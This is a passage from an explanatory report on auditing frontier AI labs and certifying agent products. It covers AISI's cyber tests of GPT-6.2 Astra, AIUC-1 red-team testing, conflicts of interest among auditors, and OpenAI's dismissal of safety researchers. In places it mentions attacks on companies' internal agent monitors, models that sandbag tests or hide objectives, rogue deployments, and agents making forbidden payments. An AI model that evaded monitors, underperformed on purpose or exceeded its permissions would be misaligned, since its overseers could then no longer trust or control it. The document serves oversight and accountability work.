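The pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. It looked beyond a single product, as AAL-2 requires, but it was short and relied heavily on information that the companies chose to share. The results may soon be out of date, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

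Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to METR's separate investigation of the breach. That investigation resembles the incident reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose, but no standing agreement requires a lab to allow one.

A standard called AEF-1 could make such arrangements easier to compare. Evaluators who follow it disclose who they are, what they examined, how their access was limited, and what they were not allowed to publish. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR (2025).

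### The UK's test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had been through a security review and that nobody had planted a way in. The models had to find a route and carry out the attack without human help.

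GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its median run cost $168.

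Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)). But that figure applies only to this network under these conditions, which helped the models in three ways:

- AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network.
- A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

AISI had already acknowledged in July that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A well-defended company might stop an attack that succeeded in the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still considered the result serious enough to call on organisations to reassess their resilience.

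Switching off the safeguards was reasonable because it shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its refusals. It also let AISI check OpenAI's rating of the models' cyber capability. OpenAI rates this capability as "Critical" if, for example, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both Astra models. This confirmation is useful because a lab could have a commercial reason to understate how dangerous its model is.

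However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The test also didn't examine OpenAI's own practices. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 12 out of 12 whether OpenAI monitored its internal agents superbly or not at all. An auditor would need other evidence to check claims like these:

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence an auditor would need |
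|---|---|
| It monitors everything its agents do, including their reasoning | A match between a sample of agent sessions and the monitoring records, and proof that someone acted on alerts |
| A model must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use | The dated result, and a log showing when employees or agents first used the model |
| Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks | The requests and scoring rules, and new attacks that OpenAI hasn't seen |

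The first two claims come from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, and the third comes from OpenAI's account of how it prepared the model for release. Even if the third is accurate, about one request in 12 got through.

Other AISI work comes closer to an audit of practice. In July 2026, AISI described its attacks on the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. These attacks test a control that a company relies on. An auditor could use results like these, but would still have to find out whether the company runs the monitor on all its agents and whether anyone reads the alerts.

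### The shortage of auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord all need an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Brundage and colleagues name only METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, and many evaluators specialise in particular risks. A single AAL-2 audit can take a team months, and the team needs experts in AI testing, security and governance.

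Many of the people best qualified to audit AI labs hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent lab employees do narrow technical work led by someone else. To find more auditors, they suggest training academic researchers and forming teams that combine accounting firms, security testers and AI specialists. They also want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, since a small firm might decline to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

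The shortage matters more for some claims than others. Ordinary security auditors already test networks and inspect logs, so they could do most of the work on the network block. Far fewer people can tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test.

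## How a single agent product is certified

A shop that wants to know whether a refund agent will pay the right people needs someone to examine the product itself, including its instructions, tools and permissions, because it can't learn this from an audit of a frontier lab. AIUC-1, a private standard, offers a certificate for individual agent products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. KPMG named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as holders when it announced a certificate for an agent of its own. BlackLine, which sells financial software, announced one on 18 November, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

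### What the standard requires

The 15 July 2026 release has 51 live requirements in six areas. AIUC supplied the text with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Area | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It doesn't show one customer's order to another |
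| Security | 10 | It can't reach services outside its authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | It doesn't insult customers or give medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | It doesn't invent a refund policy or make payments beyond its authority |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves any change of model |
| Society | 2 | It doesn't help anyone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon |

The number of requirements in an area is a poor guide to its importance. Reliability has only four, but two of them concern tool calls, which the agent uses to move money. Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's scope, risks specific to the product, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls.

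Some safeguards that a buyer might take for granted are optional. For tool calls, the vendor should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log what it does, but human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control. Tamper-evident logs and a way for users to pause or stop the agent are also optional. Singapore's guidance for agents treats human approval and the ability to stop an agent as basic duties. Because the certificate doesn't guarantee either one, a shop that wants them has to check the audit report.

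### From scoping to certificate

Most companies finish the process in four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised.

Certification starts with scoping, in which the vendor chooses what will be assessed. A vendor with several agents typically begins with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions alone or handle the most sensitive data. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore also decides which tools and data flows belong to the agent. In principle, it could leave out the payment tool and get a certificate for an agent that only reads orders. In its submission, AIUC proposes a definition for regulators to use and recommends that an assessment cover everything from prompts and model versions to credentials and spending limits.

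AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's safeguards and documents with the standard and help the vendor fill the gaps. For example, if the $50 refund limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the vendor would move it into the payment system.

Next, AIUC attacks the agent, trying to make it take unauthorised actions (AIUC's submission gives the example of a refund), open restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits against the standard, says an agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate.

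Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence. For the refund agent, this would include:

- the settings that restrict which tools it can call;
- its transaction limits;
- records of its tool calls;
- approval records, if the vendor chose that optional control.

Sensiba says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* puts more emphasis on governance, policies and processes. Both kinds of evidence matter, but only code, configuration and logs can show that the payment system rejects a refund of $51. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the Safety and Society requirements, so a buyer should check what testing was done for those requirements.

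AIUC reviews the auditor's work and issues the certificate, although it also wrote the standard and sells insurance for agents. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the vendor receives the certificate, a detailed report with test results, and a badge for its website or sales material. Most customers will see only the badge. A certified agent can have known weaknesses, since in AIUC's refund example the report also lists unresolved risks and the buyer decides whether they are acceptable.

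The certificate lasts twelve months, but the vendor needs retests at least every three months to keep it valid. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

### UiPath's certificate

UiPath (2026), which sells office automation software, announced its certificate on 9 March, with Schellman as the auditor. The certificate covered three products: Agents, the Autopilot assistant, and IXP, which extracts information from documents. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, outside evaluators tested them in more than 2,000 scenarios covering invented facts, tool misuse, data leaks, prompt injection and inappropriate content.

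If the 2,000 scenarios were divided evenly among three products and five kinds of failure, each combination would have only about 133. Even if Autopilot, for example, never misused its tools in its 133 scenarios, the 3/n rule would show with 95% confidence only that its rate of misuse under test conditions is below about 2.3%. The real split may be different, and one scenario may contain several attempts, so a buyer should check the audit report for the number of trials and failures for each product.

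UiPath had also helped develop AIUC-1 as a "founding technical contributor", so its success is weak evidence that the standard is demanding, though its results may still be right. Outsiders would learn more from knowing which companies failed and why, but companies rarely announce a failed audit.

The certificate is also easy to misread, because customers use UiPath's software to build their own agents. If the shop built its refund agent this way and connected its own payment account, UiPath's certificate wouldn't show that the shop had chosen a sensible limit. AIUC accepts this point about certificates in general and recommends a separate check of each use. Yet its standard makes it optional for platforms to document which security duties are theirs and which are the customer's.

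Certificates from different dates may not be comparable either. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, as Sensiba notes, so UiPath's March certificate predates the July requirements. A useful certificate would name the release of the standard the auditor used.

### How AIUC-1 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Many vendors already have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for their AI management system, or a SOC 2 report, which is an American type of assurance report on a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the SOC 2 criteria, and licensed independent accountants carry out the work (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

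An AIUC-1 tester would check whether the refund agent pays when a customer sends it a forged receipt. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would look at whether the vendor has a process for identifying this risk and correcting failures. A SOC 2 accountant might check who can change the payment limit and whether former employees have lost their access.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The safeguards and behaviour of a named agent product | The company's system for managing AI | Controls over the company's information systems |
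| Who may assess | Auditors accredited by AIUC, which runs the technical tests itself | Accredited certification bodies | Licensed independent accountants |
| How long the result lasts | Twelve months, with tests at least every three months | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The report covers one date or a past period; buyers usually expect a new one each year |
| What it shows about the agent's behaviour | How the tested version behaved in the chosen scenarios | Very little directly | Very little directly, though it may show who can change the agent's settings |

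The ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. A company with a faulty product can pass this audit. A badly run company can also earn AIUC-1 certification for a good product, then make that product worse with its next update. UiPath holds both certificates, and Schellman audited it for both.

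In October 2026 AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for people choosing AI tools.

The combination makes sense because an agent's safeguards depend on ordinary security. AIUC's testers might find that the refund agent never exceeds its $50 limit, but the limit offers little protection if anyone with an old password can raise it to $5,000. Some firms could probably do both parts. Sensiba, for example, announced that it became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

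But neither part audits the lab that trained the model, so "comprehensive" is too strong. A buyer should also check that both parts cover the same product and the same period. The SOC 2 part may soon change, because AICPA has proposed new criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Six versions between tests

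Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the refund agent every two weeks, or 26 a year. If AIUC tests one version each quarter, it tests four of the 26. The initial assessment also takes long enough for two to four updates, so the auditor might read the settings of one version after the testers attacked a different one.

If each update has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of six updates will break one (1 − 0.98^6). Over 26 updates, the chance is about 41%. A fault that appears at a random point in the quarter would last six and a half weeks on average before the next retest. At 10,000 refunds a month, the agent would handle about 15,000 refunds in that time, and the retest might still miss the fault.

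AIUC-1 requires some control over updates, but the vendor does this work itself. It has to define which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a major change to the instructions or the removal of a guardrail, and test those changes before release.

The standard gives a 10% shift in test performance as one example of a change that needs approval. That threshold is too loose for a reliable agent. If the share of requests it handles correctly fell from 99% to 90%, performance would drop by less than 10%, but failures would rise tenfold. A limit on the increase in failures would work better.

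### Rules for keeping a certificate valid

A certifier could require a new assessment after defined changes. AIUC recommends this to financial firms, and its list of possible triggers includes changes to models, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring and the kinds of customer an agent serves. The assessor would usually repeat only the affected work. If the vendor let the refund agent open web pages, for example, that would mean repeating the prompt-injection and tool tests but not re-examining how the vendor stores data. This saves time, but it depends on the vendor reporting changes honestly and on someone judging correctly which safeguards a change affects. Deciding which changes are large enough to require reassessment is hard, and the workshop experts called it an open research problem.

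Continuous monitoring would catch changes that nobody reported. The certifier could receive a live record of the agent's version, permissions and refund totals, and investigate if the average refund suddenly doubled. The certifier might also notice when a lab had changed the model the product runs on. But a wrong refund can look normal in the records, and customers may not want a certifier to see their data.

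The strictest option is automatic suspension. The certifier would store a hash of the approved settings, and the certificate would lapse whenever the live settings no longer matched. A public register could then show the suspension. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, would be well placed to do this because it added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR registry of technology providers in June (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The drawback is that a vendor would lose its certificate if it changed its settings to fix a security hole, so some vendors would delay the fix.

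A sensible scheme would use different rules for different changes:

| Change to the refund agent | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording in its greeting | The vendor runs its usual tests, and the certificate continues |
| Urgent security fix | The vendor releases it at once, and the certifier retests within 14 days |
| New model version | The certifier repeats the behavioural tests before the certificate covers it |
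| Access to web pages | The certificate excludes the new version until the certifier has tested it against malicious pages |
| Refund limit raised from $50 to $5,000 | The certificate lapses automatically |

Automatic suspension works best for changes to permissions, because software can detect them exactly and a higher limit can increase the damage from every existing fault. It works worst for changes to instructions, because vendors often make edits that hardly matter.

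### When another company made the model

Most vendors rent their model from a lab. AIUC's testers attack the finished product, so they learn something about the model, such as whether it follows instructions hidden in a customer's email. That result applies to the model with this product's instructions and tools, and the same model might behave differently in a coding agent.

AIUC-1's two Society requirements cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence is the lab's own test results and mitigations, so if the lab tested badly or left something out, the certificate has the same gap. The vendor also has to check how the lab handles data, security and compliance, but this isn't an audit of how the lab trained the model. A certificate for the refund agent therefore can't show that the model has no hidden objectives or that the lab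 controls its internal agents.

AIUC argues that assessing the model alone can't show whether a product has proper controls. Brundage and colleagues argue that a product audit is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Both are right, so the lab audits under the White House accord could make product certificates more useful if the labs publish enough of the results for certifiers to use.

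The vendor should also ask the lab for a fixed model version and notice of any change. If researchers find a new jailbreak for a model that 50 certified products use, the certifier may need to retest all 50. It can do that quickly only if each certificate lists the model and its version.

### Certifying one task at a time

Some products do several jobs with very different risks, and a certificate for the whole product hides this difference. For example, a shopping agent might compare kettles for a customer or buy one. A bad comparison gives the customer poor advice, but buying from a fake shop loses the customer's money.

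AIUC's "operating envelope" is the set of tasks, tools, counterparties, limits and approval rules within which an organisation allows an AI system to work. AIUC proposed it for financial firms' own decisions, not as a new type of certificate, but a certifier could adapt it to approve each task separately. The failure rates below are illustrative, and the trial counts use the 3/n rule.

| Task | Permissions | Forbidden outcome | Trials without a failure |
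|---|---|---|---|
| Compare products | Read public web pages | Places an order or shares the customer's data | 300, for a bound of 1% |
| Fill a basket | Also log in to approved shops | Places an order | 1,000, for a bound of 0.3% |
| Buy a product | Also use a card with a $50 limit | Buys something the customer didn't approve | 3,000, for a bound of 0.1% |

An agent certified only to compare products would not be approved to buy them. The software has to enforce this restriction too, because an agent that compares kettles in a browser with the customer's card saved can buy one even if its certificate doesn't cover purchases. AIUC-1 requires vendors to limit an agent's data access by task and suggests, as an option, permissions that last only for a particular subtask. A tester could check the restriction by showing the agent a page that warns of a price rise in five minutes, then looking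 in the shop's records for an order.

Certification by task would suit narrow agents better than general assistants. Reading private email and posting product reviews could each be safe alone, but an agent that does both might publish something from the email. A certifier would have to test such combinations, and an assistant with ten tasks has 45 possible pairs. The badge would also have to name the task, or a vendor certified only for comparing products could display it beside the "buy" button.

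## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

The refund agent's vendor picks and pays the auditor. The six labs that signed the White House accord will probably do the same, because the accord doesn't specify who may audit them. Most industries work this way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported that the audited company hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company, because the company decides who gets next year's contract.

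### How a client can influence an audit

A lab like the one whose 40 test machines lacked the network block can influence its audit without bribing anyone. It can limit the scope to "production systems", which excludes those 40 machines. It can allow only two weeks for testing, which gives the auditor time to read the documents but not to attack the block properly. It can ask the auditor to change "the block failed" in the draft to "coverage could be extended". If the auditor refuses, the lab can hire a different firm next year. An auditor who expects to be replaced for refusing may never suggest looking at the test machines.

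The same pressure exists for agent products. Vendors choose their own AIUC-1 auditors, and Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business. Promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which audited UiPath's agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or setting rules for assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai is especially wary of firms auditing controls they helped design, and wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start. Schellman sells these audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the claim about the accord is correct and can be checked against its text.

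According to Brown, the missing definitions already exist elsewhere. ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to be independent of the audited party, competent and sceptical, and a companion standard covers how audit firms manage quality. The European Commission drew on both for the audits of large online platforms under its Digital Services Act. The big accounting firms coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had followed its own policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

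A lab could already write ISAE 3000's independence rules into an audit contract, but the lack of criteria would still help a lab that wanted a favorable report. A lenient auditor can interpret a loose standard generously, but would have to state something false to be lenient under a precise one.

OpenAI has also set much of the agenda for its own assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published four areas and seven principles to guide their work, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. Allowing time for fixes is normal in security work, but the choice of areas matters more because assessors may miss problems outside them.

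In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR can set its own priorities, but in the first phase only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. An assessor may want to please a possible buyer as much as a client. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes terms on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are meant to address such problems.

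### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether better incentives make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify dishonest auditors. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

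The factories chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They put about half of them under new rules:

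1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

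Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

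"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. Their reports under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than the same firms' reports under the old rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

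The new rules also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these factories than at those under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

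The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. These plants also had the most reason to fear the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

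### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit safeguards resemble many of those now proposed for AI auditors, and they failed while factories hired their own auditors. This is a good reason to doubt that qualifications and rotation would be enough for AI. A small group of well-known auditors might guard their reputations more carefully than Gujarat's auditors did. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help, but point out that concentrated audit markets in the United States still failed without oversight.

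Re-checks are harder to copy. The colleges could return to the same chimney and measure the same dust with the same method. Nobody can yet re-check a claim that a model has no hidden objectives, but some claims about agents are easier:

| Claim | How a second team could re-check it |
|---|---|
| The network block covers every coding agent | Attack the block again on machines the team picks itself |
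| Fewer than 1 refund request in 1,000 ends in a forbidden payment | Run 3,000 new trials, if the vendor has kept the same version |
| Employees act on alerts about agents | Compare a new sample of alerts with later changes, though some actions leave no record |

A re-check programme for AI should start with the first two claims, and it would have to re-check a larger share of reports than Gujarat's did. Suppose each report has a 20% chance of a re-check, and a re-check always exposes a false report. An auditor who falsifies 15 reports then has about a 96% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.8^15). An auditor who has only two frontier labs as clients and falsifies both reports has a 36% chance. With so few labs, a second team could re-check part of every audit.

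The experiment also relied on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment began, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. The accord has no comparable penalties or fixed legal limits. An honest audit might therefore change less at a lab than it did at a factory.

### An insurer that writes the standard

AIUC has more roles than any auditor in Gujarat had. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. A stricter standard might deter vendors, and AIUC might lose an insurance customer if a vendor fails. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

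Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they rate. This payment arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. If AIUC has the same weakness, it will probably be most lenient towards vendors with many agents to certify.

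AIUC's founders reply, in Zeltser's account, that AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives AIUC a reason to be strict that rating agencies lack, because they don't have to repay investors when a highly rated bond defaults. The strength of this incentive depends on the sums involved. Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 by certifying and insuring a weak agent, and the weakness adds a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, so AIUC still gains by passing the agent. If the claim would be $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000, and AIUC should fail the agent. If the vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no claim to pay.

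An insurer also wants accurate information for its own use and doesn't have to share it. AIUC could discover a weakness, raise the vendor's premium or exclude that risk from the policy, and still issue the badge. Insurers also pay only up to a limit, and only to people who claim. The founders' argument is therefore strongest for common, measurable losses such as wrong refunds, and weakest for rare disasters or a flaw in one model that makes many certified agents fail at once.

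AIUC could reduce these doubts by publishing the claims record of certified agents and letting another body accredit its auditors, though it would lose some control over quality and speed if another body did the accrediting. The joint certification with AICPA partly addresses the doubts, since licensed accountants carry out the SOC 2 half under rules that AIUC didn't write.

### What the remedies would cost

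**Random assignment** stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. For frontier labs, an outside body could keep a list of qualified firms and draw one for each lab. But a new auditor may need months to understand a lab's systems, and the draw might pick a firm that also works for a rival. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about a client, and three years seems reasonable for a lab.

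**Pooled fees** remove the client's control over payment. At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, six AAL-2 audits would cost at least $6 million, which the labs can easily afford. Someone would still have to run the fund and set the fees. A flat fee would reward auditors for doing as little as possible if nobody checked their work, so the fund would also need to pay for re-checks.

**Rotation** limits how close an auditor and a client can become. But each change of auditor loses knowledge, and the client can replace one lenient firm with another. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of mandatory rotation in 2002, but lawmakers left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, their response to the accounting scandals of the time.

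**Accreditation** could exclude incompetent firms and those that helped write the controls they audit. But it could also favour big accounting firms over small groups that know more about models. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's skills, so an accreditation body could approve mixed teams instead of single firms. It should also keep checking auditors after approving them. AI auditors have no equivalent of the non-profit body created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

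**Liability** would let a shop sue a careless auditor for damages if the shop bought a refund agent because of the audit and lost $200,000. Courts have been wary of such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court did not let a lender sue a company's auditors for ordinary negligence, partly because auditors could otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people. An AI auditor that earned $1 million for an audit could face claims for far more after a serious cyberattack, and might refuse the riskiest clients. A sensible compromise would cap damages for honest mistakes, but not for fraud or for claiming to have run tests the auditor never ran.

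**Publication duties** are cheaper. A rule could require auditors to publish their fee, their other business with the client, the audit's scope, and any access the client refused. Labs would object that some of these details reveal secrets, but an auditor could leave those out and say so. The rule should also require auditors to register each audit when it starts. Otherwise a lab can drop an audit that is going badly without outsiders ever knowing about it.

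Licensed private verifiers would combine several of these remedies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition should encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods. It could also encourage them to be lenient, so the government would have to measure their results and withdraw licences from the worst.

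California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in which the state would designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm, which would give companies a strong reason to take part but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Virginia has ordered a study of whether "independent verification organizations" for AI are feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Brown notes that several other states are discussing similar proposals.

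Gujarat licensed its private auditors too. A state licence will not solve the problem by itself if the company still chooses and pays its verifier. For the six labs, the most promising arrangement is probably to have an outside body assign auditors for three years, pool the fees, and have a second team re-check part of the work. The labs could agree to this without a new law, but none has much reason to propose it, because each would give up the power to replace an auditor it dislikes.

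### Whether employees can speak to evaluators

An auditor also depends on what employees say, and is unlikely to look for 40 unprotected test machines that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, has raised doubts about how freely its employees can talk to outsiders.

Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

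OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

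The researchers dispute this, and each gave a different account of the reason:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- **Wang** said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked.
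- **Balesni** said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter adds that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site, and worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

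Outsiders can't settle who is right, since OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have their own reputations to protect. A company has good reasons to punish the misuse of confidential information, even by people who care about safety. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could silence other employees, who now know that METR's main contact lost his job and blames his conversations with METR. Unless the rules are very clear, employees are safest giving auditors short answers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

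Whistleblowing policies only partly solve this problem. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, has an anonymous hotline, and confirms that they may report to government agencies. METR is not a government agency, so that right doesn't clearly protect an engineer who speaks to it. In an undated comparison, AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from a frontier lab and found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy.

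Under the November agreements, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement. Even so, many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

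The rule on confirmation has a fair purpose, because an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. It would do little harm in the case of the 40 machines, since the auditor could inspect them. It would do much more harm if an engineer said that a manager had told the team to ignore an alert, and there was no written record of the instruction. OpenAI could decline to confirm the engineer's account, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined. Apollo would also have to tell OpenAI what it had heard when asking for confirmation, which in a small team might reveal the source.

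Auditors could protect employees better by choosing whom to interview, meeting them without managers present, and combining several people's accounts before asking the lab to confirm anything. They could also ask the lab for a written list of the subjects that employees may discuss. An employee who kept to the list could cite it if the lab later objected.

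## What a company loses when it breaks a voluntary promise

If an auditor finds 40 test machines without a network block, the lab can spend money and time fixing them or leave them alone. It loses nothing by leaving them alone unless someone with power over it finds out and acts.

### A simple model

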